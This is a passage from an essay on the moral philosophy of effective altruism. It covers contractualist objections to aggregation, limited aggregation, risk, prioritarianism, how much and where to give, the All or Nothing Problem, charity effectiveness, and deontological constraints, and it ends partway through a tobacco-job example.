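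Scanlon's best-known example, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is Jones, a technician receiving very painful electric shocks in the transmitter room of a television station. Someone can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of the World Cup final. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, a 2023 Rethink Priorities post by Fischer and an anonymous collaborator, retells the story with a ten-minute interruption and millions of viewers. A utilitarian has to consider how many people are watching. A contractualist compares Jones with each viewer in turn, and no viewer's complaint about missing ten minutes of football is nearly as strong as his. The viewers can't pool their complaints, because only individuals can object to how someone treats them.

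People do accept small risks of death for small benefits, as Alastair Norcross pointed out. A woman with a headache may drive two miles to buy aspirin and two miles back. Roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles driven on American roads, so her risk of causing or suffering a death is about 1 in 20 million. If twenty million people make such a trip, about one of them will die, and few of us think they should all have stayed at home. This suggests that 20 million headaches might be worth a life. If so, MacAskill and Pummer's invented numbers, which equate a life with only 100,000 headaches, would greatly overrate each headache.

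But the woman chooses a risk for her own benefit, while Jones gets nothing from the football. In his case, everyone also knows from the start who will suffer, and contractualists disagree about how much that matters.

Parfit suggests that some resistance to adding up benefits may come from concern for whoever is worst off. He asks whether we should save one deaf person from paralysis rather than any number of paralysed people from deafness. Paralysis may be the greater harm, but anyone we don't save would end up both deaf and paralysed, and so equally badly off. If you think the numbers matter here, your objection to adding up headaches may not be that large harms always outweigh any number of smaller ones.

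He also separates two claims that Taurek treats as one. Someone can accept that a vast number of headaches would be a worse outcome than a death, and still think we ought to prevent the death because the dying person has the more urgent claim. They can therefore keep Harsanyi's theorem, which ranks outcomes, and reject the utilitarian's conclusion about whom to help. This distinction helps effective altruists less, because doing the most good would still mean curing the headaches unless they also accept a constraint against it.

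### Counting only claims that are close enough

Most people seem to want a middle position, in which many cases of paralysis can outweigh one death but no number of headaches can. Philosophers call this limited aggregation. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014) defends a version in which a person's claim is stronger the more she would gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. We then add up only the claims that are strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with them.

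*Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve 2015) reports an online survey of 532 people by Korbinian Rueger. It asked whether a large enough number of cases of paraplegia, or of headaches, could take priority over a young adult's life. Of the respondents, 63.9 per cent said yes to paraplegia and no to headaches, 31.2 per cent said no to both, and only 4.1 per cent gave the utilitarian answer of yes to both. Most were philosophy students at the London School of Economics or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so the figures don't represent the public, or even philosophers.

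Voorhoeve bases his test for which claims count on the permission to favour oneself. A man facing paraplegia may use his only dose of medicine to save his legs rather than a stranger's life. We can therefore sympathise with his wish to put his own claim first, so that claim counts. He may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so a claim to headache relief doesn't count against a life. Taurek's argument about David is similar, but Voorhoeve concludes only that a bystander should take the man's legs into account, not that the bystander may save them instead of the stranger's life.

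The test also gives a plausible answer when GiveWell weighs a child's life against extra consumption for poor families. A very poor woman would surely do no wrong by keeping money that would double her consumption for a year, even if it might have saved a stranger's child. Her claim therefore counts, and GiveWell can add it to similar claims.

### When the middle position becomes inconsistent

Tomlin (2017) examines such views in *On Limited Aggregation* using three sizes of harm. In the example, ten severe impairments outweigh one death, and ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment, but mild impairments never count against a death.

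Suppose we can help either ten people with severe impairments or a hundred with mild ones. We should help the hundred. Now suppose we have a third option, to save one dying person. The mild impairments no longer count, and the ten people with severe impairments outweigh the dying person, so we should help the ten. Adding an option we do not choose has changed which of the other two we should choose. If we compare the groups two at a time, the ranking is also circular, because the ten beat the dying person, the hundred beat the ten, and the dying person beats the hundred. Horton (2021) treats both results as serious difficulties for views of this kind.

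Tomlin finds the existing replies to these problems convincing. He argues that even a utilitarian's choices can go in a circle when they are about whom to pick rather than which outcome is better. Suppose a prize can go to one of three people, and the third would be miserable about losing to the first in particular. The utilitarian may pick the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. She can explain that the third person losing to the first is a different outcome from the third losing to the second. A defender of limited aggregation can similarly say that relieving mild impairments is a different act when it means leaving someone to die.

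Tomlin's new objection arises when people in the same group have different needs. Group A has one dying person and group B has ten people with severe impairments, so we help group B. Then ten people with mild impairments join each group. Both groups have gained the same claims, so the decision should stay the same. But the newcomers' claims count in group A, where they compete with severe impairments, and not in group B, where they compete with a death. If the case for helping group B was only slightly stronger, adding the newcomers means we help group A instead.

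Comparing every claim with the strongest one anywhere, including in the same group, would solve this case, because neither set of newcomers would count, but it would create a worse one. A hundred people with mild impairments rightly outweigh ten with severe ones. If somebody who is dying replaces one of the hundred, the mild impairments stop counting and the ten severe impairments outweigh the one death. The whole group of a hundred then goes without help because one of its members is in greater danger.

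Van Gils answers Tomlin by matching claims against one another in sequence rather than measuring every claim against a single anchor. Ten mild impairments on one side could then cancel ten on the other. Van Gils acknowledges that such a view must still settle how to pair the claims and what to do with partial leftovers. An approach like this may work, but its defenders will need more complicated rules than they first supposed, and they will have to justify each rule by more than the fact that it gives the right answer about headaches. Utilitarians avoid these puzzles by accepting an answer that most people find repugnant.

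### Risk before and after the fact

Jones is certain to suffer if nobody helps him, but charities mostly reduce risks. Contractualists disagree about how strong a claim someone has to help when she will probably be fine without it. Ex ante contractualists compare people's prospects before the outcome is known, while ex post contractualists consider the harms that people will actually suffer, whoever those people turn out to be.

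Suppose each of 1,000 malaria nets lowers one child's risk of death by half a percentage point, saving five children on average. The same money could rescue one miner who is otherwise certain to die. An ex ante contractualist compares a half-per-cent chance of rescue for each child with certain rescue for the miner, and is likely to choose the miner. An ex post contractualist expects five more children to die without the nets. Each of them would lose at least as much as the miner, so the greater number of lives saved counts in favour of the nets.

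The ex post view looks better here, because five deaths are no less serious when nobody can predict who will die. But Johann Frick has argued that it has trouble with vaccines. If a vaccine spares nearly every child an unpleasant illness but kills one in several million, every parent has good reason to accept it beforehand. Afterwards, though, the child who died seems to have a much stronger complaint than any child who would have been ill without the vaccine.

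Steuwer proposes that only objective risk should weaken a claim. On that view, if it were already settled which children would catch malaria, not knowing who they are would presumably give us no reason to discount their claims. The difficulty is working out how much of the risk is objective and how much reflects our ignorance.

Rethink Priorities illustrates a problem with the ex ante view using a choice between Amy, who has a 50 per cent chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people, who each have a 1 per cent chance. Someone can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Removing hers saves half a life on average, while removing theirs saves two. Rethink Priorities argues that an ex ante contractualist should probably still help Amy, because her claim is fifty times as strong as anyone else's.

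If none of the 201 people yet knew who would be Amy, they might prefer a policy of helping the 200. Each person would have about a 1 per cent chance of dying if rescuers always helped whoever was Amy, and about a 0.25 per cent chance if they always helped the 200. This resembles another of Harsanyi's arguments, in which an impartial observer chooses as if she had an equal chance of being anyone. A contractualist can answer that Amy does know who she is, and that her earlier preference for the policy is a poor justification to her for her death, but each of the 200 can also ask why the policy should have changed.

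### *If Contractualism, Then AMF*

The Against Malaria Foundation, or AMF, gives out malaria nets. Rethink Priorities argues that contractualists should generally prefer such work to reducing the risk of human extinction, even if preventing extinction would do far more expected good. The argument has three steps:

1. We should prevent a few grave harms rather than many much smaller ones, as Jones's case suggests.
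2. We should likewise remove large risks to a few people rather than much smaller risks of similar harms to many.
3. Nets reduce some people's risk of death by much more than work on extinction reduces anyone's.

Suppose one grant could either lower the risk of extinction this century by one hundredth of a percentage point or give nets to a million children, lowering each child's risk of death by 0.6 points. With 8.3 billion people alive, the first option saves 830,000 of them on average and the second saves 6,000. But the nets lower each child's risk sixty times as much as the first option lowers anyone's. A contractualist who would help Amy therefore has much the same reason to pay for the nets. According to the post, considering possible future people doesn't change the answer, because any particular one of them is so unlikely to exist.

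Rethink Priorities acknowledges that its argument assumes the ex ante view, which Scanlon himself rejects, though Emma Curran has argued that ex post contractualists should reach the same conclusion. It leaves open whether contractualists think donors have any obligation to give. It also accepts that work on AI would take priority if the danger to people now alive were high enough and donors could reduce it enough.

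That last concession is a large one. Critics point out that malaria kills fewer than 0.3 per cent of people a year where AMF works, and its nets last about two years, so even a perfect net would lower an average person's risk by only about 0.6 percentage points. If $100 million a year could lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by a full percentage point, everyone alive would gain more from that than from a net, including the children who would have slept under the nets. But a single gift of $100,000 could hardly achieve that. The answer may therefore depend on whether a donor considers her own gift or everyone's gifts together, and nothing in the ex ante view determines which she should consider.

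Another criticism is that Scanlon's theory is about which general principles nobody could reasonably reject, not about claims to aid. People might accept a principle that allows some spending against catastrophes, for the same reason that they accept paying for a fire brigade. This seems right, but the principle would still need to be justifiable to a parent whose child died for lack of a bed net. The post is persuasive on that point, but less persuasive that the parent's complaint must always prevail, however many other people would be at risk.

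The post also considers whether contractualists should put injustice before need. In its example, Bill has maliciously broken Ann's window, and he can either mend it or save Carl, a stranger, from an agonising death. Ann has a just claim against him, but Carl's is much more urgent. Rethink Priorities similarly doubts that contractualists in a rich country could justify helping homeless compatriots ahead of far worse-off people abroad.

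### Priority to the worst off

Effective altruists can also give extra weight to people who are badly off without giving up adding. Prioritarians do this by making each additional unit of welfare count for less as a person's welfare rises. The square root is one simple way. Suppose a donor can help either Ann, who has 4 units of welfare, or Bob, who has 25:

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare before | 4 | 25 |
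| Welfare after | 9 | 35 |
| Utilitarian value of the gain | 5 | 10 |
| Prioritarian value of the gain | √9 − √4 = 1.00 | √35 − √25 = 0.92 |

The utilitarian helps Bob, who gains twice as much, while the prioritarian helps Ann. Utilitarians already accept that $100 brings a poor woman more welfare than it brings a rich one. Prioritarians also give extra weight to the welfare itself when it goes to someone worse off.

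In *Effective Altruism and Its Critics* (2017), the political theorist Iason Gabriel objected that ranking programmes by cost-effectiveness can neglect the people who need help most. The very poorest people often live in remote places, can't read or have disabilities, so a charity can lift more people out of poverty by concentrating on those easier to reach. Mark Goldring, then head of Oxfam GB, made a related complaint in 2016. Sending children to school costs more in South Sudan than in Bangladesh, but he thought working only in Bangladesh would abandon the South Sudanese children.

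Chappell replies that a charity with a limited budget will abandon some children whatever it does. If it sends 100 children to school in South Sudan when it could have sent 1,000 in Bangladesh, it leaves 900 more without schooling. He thinks it is individuals who matter, and that a Bangladeshi child shouldn't miss out because a charity wants to help every country.

This is a good answer to Goldring, who worried about leaving out a whole group, but it doesn't fully answer Gabriel. He can agree that only individuals matter and say that some of them are much worse off than others. Whether that changes the choice depends on the numbers. Suppose schooling is worth 4 units of welfare to each child, the Bangladeshi children start with 16, and the prioritarian values each child's welfare by its square root. Each Bangladeshi child then gains 0.472, for a total of 472 across 1,000 children. Even if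 the South Sudanese children start with nothing, each gains 2, for a total of only 200 across 100 children, so the prioritarian would still choose Bangladesh. If the same money could educate 300 children in South Sudan, their total would be 600, and she would choose them.

Anyone who wants to help the 100 must therefore give the worst off much more weight than a square root does. She could adopt the maximin principle, which always favours whoever is worst off, but she would then have to educate one South Sudanese child rather than any number of slightly better-off Bangladeshis. A charity could instead hold a lottery that gave South Sudan one chance in eleven, in proportion to the number of children it could help there. On average, this would provide about 82 fewer school places than choosing Bangladesh outright. Parfit considered a similar argument for tossing coins but thought the number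 of people helped outweighed it, since "making more depend on luck will not abolish bad luck".

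## From doing good to doing the most good

A charity's finding that school places are cheaper in Bangladesh than in South Sudan doesn't show how much anyone has to spend on schooling, or whether a donor who pays for the more expensive places does anything wrong. The amateur cellist may likewise wonder how much of her savings she must give away, and whether the money she does give must go where it does the most good.

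Utilitarians are strict about both how much people give and where they give it. Some effective altruists hope to be lenient about the amount but strict about where it goes, which would let them criticise wasteful giving without telling anyone to live austerely.

### How much to give

Singer's strong principle is that people must prevent something bad unless doing so would sacrifice something comparably important. It applies again after every gift. Suppose the cellist, who earns $60,000 a year, gives $4,000 and saves a child. She then has to consider the next $4,000, and a holiday, a car and a spare bedroom all matter less than another child's life. She may stop only when giving more would cause her or her daughter about as much suffering as it would prevent. Singer accepted in 1972 that this would mean living almost as poorly as a Bengali refugee. She could keep her bus fare and work clothes,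 because losing her job would leave her with less to give. In *The Life You Can Save* (2009), he proposed a much easier public standard, starting at about 5 per cent of a comfortable income, because he thought more people would meet it, but he did not withdraw the principle.

The principle is less demanding if the freedom to keep something valuable is itself morally important. Pummer argues in *Risky Giving* that a giver's large sacrifice can matter morally about as much as a much greater harm to someone else, so Singer's premise need not require anyone to give until she is poor. On this reading, most people could accept the premise but would still disagree about which sacrifices are large enough.

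Bernard Williams thought utilitarians misunderstood what such sacrifices involve. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), he described George, an unemployed chemist with a family, who hates chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that makes them offers him a job. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it and speed up the work. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams replied that a person can't treat the commitments his life is built on as more preferences to add up, and that asking him to do so attacks his integrity.

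Williams's argument supports protecting whatever gives a person's life its direction, which is much less than everything she enjoys. Giving up music might threaten the cellist's integrity, but playing her old cello for another year instead of replacing it would not. Williams also does not show that every deep commitment deserves protection, since a man could build his life around vintage sports cars.

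Samuel Scheffler, in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), proposed a permission that covers ordinary interests as well. Each person may give her own interests some multiple, $M$, of the weight she gives other people's. In its simplest form, she may keep her money when

$$M \times \text{cost to her} \geq \text{benefit to others}$$

Suppose a cellist could spend $4,000 on a better cello, which is worth as much to her as half a year of life, or donate it and give a child 60 more years. If $M$ is 200, she may count the cello as 100 years, which is more than the child's 60, so she may buy it. If $M$ is 50, she may count it as only 25, so she must give. But each gift leaves her poorer, which makes the next one a greater sacrifice. At $M = 50$, she may stop once another gift would be as bad for her as losing 1.2 years of life. A utilitarian, for whom $M$ is 1, would have her go on until it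 would be as bad as losing 60.

Scheffler does not specify $M$, though how much his view demands depends almost entirely on it. The permission also sets no upper limit on what morality can require. As Pummer (2016) points out in *Whether and Where to Give*, a person would have to make any sacrifice, however terrible, if enough good would come of it.

Liam Murphy limits what each person must give to what they would owe if everyone did their part. Suppose $200 a year from every well-off adult would pay for all the nets, medicines and vaccines that poor children need. On Murphy's view, the cellist owes only about $200 even if nearly everyone else gives nothing, because it would be unfair to make her cover their shares too. Singer had already rejected a similar argument about £5 donations. The unfairness is real, but the people who refuse to give are responsible for it, and the children bear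 the consequences. If two children were drowning in a pond and one of two bystanders walked away, few people would excuse the other for leaving after rescuing one child.

In *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004), Garrett Cullity derives a limit on the duty to help from the reasons for helping. People have no duty to help someone get what it would be wrong for him to have. A man's need for a lift to a house he plans to burgle gives nobody a duty to drive him. Saving a stranger's life is important largely because she can go on to have friendships, projects and music. If it were wrong for the cellist to have these things while others were in need, Cullity argues, the stranger's interest in them could not require anyone to help her. So people may keep the central goods of a life, though not expensive versions when cheaper ones are about as good.

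The argument is ingenious but hasty. The burglar's aim is wrong in itself, whereas on an extreme view the cellist's music is objectionable only because of what else the money could buy. A poor stranger whose friendships do not lead to anyone's death could still have a strong claim to help in keeping them.

Kant held that people have a duty to help others, but he didn't specify how much. He thought nobody could consistently want a world in which people never helped one another, because everyone sometimes needs help. He called this duty of beneficence imperfect. It requires a person to make other people's happiness one of her aims but leaves her latitude about whom to help, how and how much, whereas a perfect duty, such as the duty not to make lying promises, prescribes or forbids particular acts. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant added that she should not give so much that she ends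 up needing help herself. He also warned that latitude lets people limit one duty by another, such as love of neighbours by love of parents, but doesn't let them make exceptions. Kantians disagree about how strict this makes the duty. A person who never helps anyone clearly fails it, while someone who gives a tenth of her income to a middling charity seems to fulfil it.

All these limits protect the giver from excessive burdens. In "The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection" (2007), David Sobel replies that lenient moralities impose burdens too, on the people who go without help. In his example, Sally will die unless Joe gives her one of his two healthy kidneys. Requiring the gift places a serious burden on Joe, but letting him refuse leaves Sally with a greater one. Anyone who calls only the morality that requires the gift too demanding has already assumed that burdens morality requires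 people to take on matter more than burdens it allows them to suffer when nobody helps.

Many people have independent grounds for that assumption, for instance that Joe's body is his own, so Sobel hasn't shown that Singer is right. But the size of the sacrifice alone can't refute Singer. If the cellist may keep her $4,000 and a child in Borno dies as a result, the child loses far more from that permission than the cellist would have lost from a duty to give.

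Davis takes the opposite extreme from Singer, arguing that people have no unchosen obligation to contribute to aid. He calls this view "rights minimalism" and considers it compatible with at least some prominent descriptions of effective altruism. MacAskill's definition is an obvious candidate, because it applies only to resources people have already set aside.

### The All or Nothing Problem

Joe Horton's 2017 article "The All or Nothing Problem" concerns a building that is about to collapse on two children. You can do nothing, save one child by letting the building crush your arms, or save both children at exactly the same cost. Two judgements seem right:

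1. You may save neither child, because losing your arms is a very large sacrifice.
2. It is wrong to save only one, because saving the other as well would cost you nothing more.

Now suppose you dislike one of the children and aren't going to save both. Your remaining options are to let both die, which is permissible, or to save only one, which is wrong. It seems to follow that you ought to let both die. That is absurd, because surely you shouldn't be discouraged from saving the child you are willing to save.

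Horton solves this by giving up the first judgement whenever someone is willing to make the sacrifice. If you would accept losing your arms to save one child, you can't use that loss as an excuse, so you ought to save both. If you won't, you ought to do the next best thing and save one.

Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, finds two difficulties with Horton's view. First, it implies that nobody who makes a sacrifice for others goes beyond duty, because being willing to make the sacrifice turns it into a duty. Second, it seems to require less of selfish people. One bystander might be willing to lose their arms to help others but love them too much to go through with it, while another never considers helping. Both keep their arms, but Horton's view implies that only the first did wrong.

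Pummer keeps both of Horton's original judgements and rejects the step that connects them. To show why, he imagines a button that saves a hundred children but drops you into a pit of red-hot coals. A second button does the same and also saves another child's foot. You may press neither. Pressing the first is wrong, since you would be letting a child lose a foot for no reason. But it would be ridiculous to conclude that, if you won't press the second, you must let the hundred die.

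He therefore argues for conditional permissions. In the collapsing building, you ought to save both children or neither, but if you aren't going to save both, you may save one or none. If you could save three children for the same sacrifice, you ought to save all three or none, and if you aren't going to save all three, you ought to save two or none. This means that a wrong act can be morally better than a permissible one, which sounds odd in general but not in the case of the hundred children.

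*Something Is Okay!* instead rejects the second judgement, arguing that people may help others without helping as much as they can. This removes the paradox, but it implies that someone who leaves the second child under the rubble has done nothing wrong. That is hard to accept when he could have rescued her with no extra sacrifice.

McMahan (2018), in *Doing Good and Doing the Best*, tests the problem with a racist who would lose a great deal by saving two people, one white and one black, and is willing to bear that loss only to save the white one. McMahan can't believe that the white person must die because of the racist's attitudes. He suggests that some acts are wrong but not impermissible, because the agent ought to do something else but the act is still better than some permissible alternative. He isn't sure this is coherent. Pummer can say much the same using a conditional permission,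 without adding a category between the permissible and the impermissible.

### From rescue to charity

For donors, the problem is a conditional obligation. A donor may be free to keep $1,000, but if she gives it away, perhaps she must give it where it does much more good. In *Whether and Where to Give*, Pummer supports this with a case in which one runaway train is heading for a single stranger and another for a hundred. You can stop either train, but only by losing an arm. Pummer thinks you may do nothing, but that it would be wrong to sacrifice your arm to save the one when the same sacrifice would save the hundred. But about half of the more than 300 people he had asked found it plausible that anyone free to keep her money is also free to give it to whatever charity she likes.

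Some readers might respond by giving nothing, to avoid doing wrong. Pummer replies that refusing to give for that reason may itself be wrong, or may at least reflect badly on the person. He also suspects that a few donors switching to much better charities would make up for many who stopped giving.

McMahan, who supports effective altruism, doubts that charity resembles these rescues closely enough. Leona Helmsley, an American billionaire who died in 2007, left most of her estate to a charitable trust whose first stated purpose was the care of dogs. McMahan thinks most of the money was not morally hers to keep or to direct. Spending the rest on people would have been worse for the dogs it helped, so she had a reason to withhold it from people. It would also have been worse for Helmsley, who cared about dogs and apparently disliked most people.

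McMahan's explanation depends on when the donor bears the cost. In an example from Shelly Kagan, someone enters a burning building, finds a child and a caged bird, and carries out the bird. She has already taken the risk, so she could have saved the child at no further risk, and leaving him was wrong. McMahan then puts the child and the bird near separate entrances, with time to use only one. If the rescuer chooses the bird's entrance, she is never able to save the child without taking a further risk. Donors are in the same position, because they choose a charity before they part with the money.

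This difference in timing can't be the whole explanation. In Pummer's train case, as in McMahan's case of the two entrances, you choose before you make the sacrifice, yet it still seems wrong to give up your arm to save one person instead of a hundred. McMahan finds it counterintuitive that the rescuer could permissibly choose the bird's entrance, and he allows that doing so may be wrong in his weaker sense.

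His point about what donors care about is harder to answer. If the cellist sent her $1,000 to a malaria charity instead of her father's hospice, she would give up the money and the chance to support the place that looked after him. Pummer agrees that such a sacrifice can justify a gift that does slightly less good, but not one that does far less. If saving the hundred strangers meant catching a sore throat as well as losing an arm, it would still be wrong to save the one. He finds the obligation less plausible as the donor's extra sacrifice grows. Whether the cellist may choose the hospice therefore depends on how much she would mind giving elsewhere and how much more good the other charity does.

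Pummer's obligation is much easier to defend within a single cause. Someone who wants to fight blindness may care equally about every charity that does so, and would then have no personal reason to choose one that restores far less sight.

Sinclair (2018), in *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?*, objects to the moral outlook behind the argument. He calls it "half-hearted non-consequentialism" because it assumes that people should do what is best, then excuses them when the sacrifice is too great. A more thorough non-consequentialist starts from duties and from the claims people have on one another. She can condemn saving one child and leaving the other when saving both requires no further sacrifice, because the second child then has a claim to be rescued. But she need not think that every optional kindness must do as much good as possible. For example, someone who buys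 a round of drinks needs no excuse for not buying them for strangers who would benefit more.

Horton and Pummer (2017), in *Effective altruism for everyone*, partly anticipate this. Their main principle, Costless Good, holds that it is wrong to bear a cost to promote a good when the same cost would promote a greater one. They acknowledge that this is controversial and offer a weaker principle, Costless Aid, based on people's claims to help. Sinclair replies that the weaker principle depends on extensive duties to rescue individuals, which many people dispute, and may not always favour the larger number when claims conflict. He seems right that it covers fewer gifts, but it could still cover a choice between two health charities if distant patients have any claim on donors at all.

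In *Effectiveness and Demandingness* (2020), Berkey concludes that conditional obligations apply to only a narrow range of gifts, and that effective altruists must therefore hold that well-off people have fairly demanding duties to give. Pummer defends such a duty in *The Rules of Rescue* (2023). He argues that strangers' needs give people reasons that make helping obligatory unless something such as cost, autonomy or a special relationship justifies refusing, and that these reasons add up across the people in need. He concludes that "a significant proportion of us" (quoted in Sinclair) must spend at least 10 per cent of our time and money on helping others, and that those who spend exactly 10 per cent must spend it in the most cost-effective way.

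### Permissions without a cost, and morality without a threshold

So far, the main reason people may do less good has been that doing more would require a sacrifice. Pummer (2025), in *Compensated Altruism and Moral Autonomy*, argues that sacrifice can't explain every case. In Pummer's example, you could spend your working life in medicine or in music. You would enjoy both equally, but medicine pays far more and would leave you better off overall. You would also save many lives as a doctor and none as a musician. Although medicine is better for you and for everyone else, most people would say you may choose music.

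Pummer bases this permission on autonomy, which can allow people to choose between options with different valuable features. He does not think it removes the constant reasons to help distant strangers. In 2016 he doubted that moral freedom could justify doing less good when doing more required no extra sacrifice. The new permission is narrower than that general freedom because it applies only when the options differ in what is valuable about them. It would not apply to someone choosing between two equally appealing blindness charities. It might apply to a donor choosing between an opera house and malaria nets, though how much good she could forgo would remain an open question.

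In *Morality by Degrees* (2020), Alastair Norcross defends scalar consequentialism, the view that acts are better or worse than their alternatives but not, at the fundamental level, right or wrong. This view doesn't need a line between what is required and what is optional. Saving both children is better than saving one, which is better than saving none. The All or Nothing Problem can't arise, because it needs a permissible act to compare with a wrong one. The disadvantage is that walking past the drowning child is only much worse than pulling her out, whereas most people think it is also forbidden.

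A donor can use a scalar ranking without accepting that all of morality works this way. Chappell does so when he treats a generous but second-best gift as a mistake that nobody has standing to criticise, except perhaps when the choice is very wasteful. He also notes that people might be stricter about where a gift goes than about its size because giving more leaves the donor with less, which is a natural excuse for not doing it, while redirecting a gift is usually a small sacrifice. Limiting the ranking's role in this way seems safest for effective altruists, because it gives the cellist a reason to prefer the malaria charity to the hospice without requiring them to prove that she would wrong anyone by choosing the hospice.

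### How much charities differ

The cellist's attachment to the hospice would easily justify her choice if the best charities did only slightly more good than the rest, but effective altruists think the differences are enormous. In a well-known example that Pummer takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, $40,000 can train one guide dog for a blind American or pay for trachoma surgery for 2,000 people in Africa, at $20 each. This comparison overstates the benefit of the surgery. Trachoma turns the eyelashes inwards so that they scratch the eye, and turning them back mostly prevents further damage but seldom restores lost sight.

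In 2013, Ord published wider evidence drawn from estimates for 108 health programmes in a 2006 reference work, *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*. He measured how many disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) each programme averted per $1,000.

| Programme | DALYs averted per $1,000 | How many times as much the best one averts |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 300 | 1 |
| Median | 5 | 60 |
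| Worst | 0.02 | 15,000 |

The larger ratio is less useful, since few donors choose between the best programme and the worst. Mistakes also collect at the top of such a list, because a programme can get there by being excellent or by having an estimate that is far too high. In 2011 GiveWell checked the same reference work's figure for treating intestinal worms, $3.41 per DALY, and found errors that, once corrected, raised it to $326.43. That is about 3 DALYs per $1,000 instead of 293, which would drop the treatment from near the top of Ord's scale to below the median.

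Even accurate estimates for types of programme don't show what one more gift to a particular charity will do. Pummer acknowledges assuming that differences in charities' average results carry over to the effects of further donations. That assumption may be false if a charity has already reached the places where its work is cheapest, or has more money than it can spend well. The differences are also smaller among carefully screened charities. GiveWell's averages for its recommended programmes run from about $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved. A donor gains most by choosing from such a list, and picking the wrong programme from it reduces her effect by at most about a third.

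Most people don't realise how much charities may differ in effectiveness. In "Donors Vastly Underestimate Differences in Charities' Effectiveness" (2020), Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked several groups to compare the most effective charities helping the global poor with the average one. Members of the public typically thought the best were 1.5 times as effective, while effective altruists said 50 times and experts in relevant fields said 100. The experts' answer was also a judgement rather than a measurement, and people may have had different "average" charities in mind. But even if the true ratio were a tenth of the experts' estimate, it would still be far above the public's.

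This affects how harshly one can judge ordinary donors. Pummer thinks it is a serious moral failing to deliberately refuse to do much more good at no extra cost. A donor who believes that the best charity does only 50% more good than her favourite isn't deliberately refusing to do much more good. When Caviola and colleagues told participants how large the difference was, participants gave more to the most effective charity and less to the average one.

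## Rights and promises as limits on maximising

A moral permission to buy a cello instead of donating the money lets a person do less good than she could. Most deontologists also believe in constraints, which forbid her to do more good by certain means, such as killing, stealing or lying.

The standard example comes from Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. A surgeon has five patients who will die today without transplants. Two need a lung, two a kidney and one a heart. A healthy visitor with the right blood type comes in for a check-up, and the surgeon could save all five by killing him and sharing out his organs. Nearly everyone thinks she must not do it, even though five lives are worth more than one.

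Utilitarians usually reply that people would avoid hospitals if surgeons killed visitors. If the example stipulates that nobody will ever find out, they can add that no real surgeon could be sure of that, and that a surgeon willing to kill whenever it seemed to do more good than harm would be dangerous. These are good reasons for real surgeons not to kill visitors, but they are unlikely to be the visitor's own reasons for objecting.

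Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat people "merely as a means". A taxi passenger uses the driver as a means, but the driver has agreed to the trip and has his own purpose in making it. One of Kant's examples, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it when he knows he can't. The lender can't agree to what the man is really doing, because the plan works only if the lender doesn't know about it. The surgeon likewise uses the visitor for a purpose the visitor has had no chance to refuse.

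Robert Nozick gave a different ground in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought that rights are side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of minimising the total number of rights violations. Like Rawls, he appealed to the separateness of persons. The visitor has only one life, and no larger being gains when the visitor dies. Nozick left open whether rights may be violated to prevent a catastrophe. He also thought that taxing people to help the poor violated the taxpayers' rights, which most deontologists deny, so anyone who appeals to rights has to say which rights people have.

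Kant's ban on using people merely as means doesn't cover every killing that people condemn. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019) uses a case from Foot in which you are driving to a beach to save five people from the tide, and the only path is too narrow to avoid a walker. Running her over wouldn't be using her as a means, since you would be delighted if she weren't there. Most people still think you may not do it. To explain this, deontologists tend to rely on the broader principle that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to benefit them by the same amount.

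### Killing one to prevent five killings

Suppose five murderers are each about to kill a different person, and you can stop them only by killing a sixth. A constraint against killing forbids this, even though obeying it leads to five killings rather than one. Samuel Scheffler, who defended people's permission to favour their own interests, argued in 1982 that nobody had explained why we should respect constraints when breaking one would prevent more violations of the same kind.

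One explanation for the constraint against killing is that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves. But the constraint can't just be a matter of minimising one's own number of victims. Suppose you poisoned five people yesterday, now regret it, and can save them only with organs from a sixth person. If you kill her, you will have killed one person instead of five, but killing her still seems wrong.

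A second explanation is that you owe the duty not to kill to the person you would kill. The sixth person can complain that you are about to kill her. The five can complain about their murderers and ask you for help, but a claim to help doesn't normally include a claim to somebody else's body. This explains why a duty not to kill differs from a duty to minimise killings, but not why one person's claim not to be killed should defeat five people's claims to rescue.

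Frances Kamm appeals to people's moral status to explain why it is wrong to kill one person to prevent five killings. If this were permissible, it would be permissible to treat any of us that way, and everyone would be less inviolable. The five killings don't change anyone's status, because they are wrong. Shelly Kagan and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen have replied that people could have another kind of status, based on how much others must do to save them. A constraint against killing lowers that status for everyone, so Kamm needs a reason to think inviolability matters more.

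The puzzle remains, but it doesn't refute constraints. A deontologist can accept that five killings are a worse outcome than one and still deny that people may use any means necessary to bring about the better outcome. She rejects the premise that people must always do the most good possible, and effective altruists don't need that premise.

### "Without violating constraints"

MacAskill and Pummer consider the objection that people who always tried to do the most good would harm others, steal, lie and neglect their families. They first reply that someone can try to do the most good in part of her life without always trying to. They then admit that this reply isn't wholly satisfactory, because a perfect effective altruist, who would always try to do the most good, might still have to violate constraints. Their definition of effective altruism therefore includes the words "without violating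 constraints".

With the added clause, a surgeon who kills the visitor is not practising effective altruism. But the clause doesn't specify which constraints exist or how strict they are. MacAskill and Pummer's examples include obligations to put friends and family ahead of strangers, so the clause may restrict much more than killing and theft. It restricts nothing for a utilitarian, who believes there are no constraints to violate. Most effective altruists lean towards consequentialism, so many could accept the amended definition without changing their views.

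Members who believe in constraints still have to decide what violates them. Suppose a tobacco company offers a woman a job running its advertising. She would give away $200,000 a year, enough to save 50 children at $4,000 each. Her campaigns would lead to 30 deaths a year from smoking. If she refused, the company would hire someone slightly less talented, whose campaigns would lead to 28 deaths a year and who would give nothing to charity.

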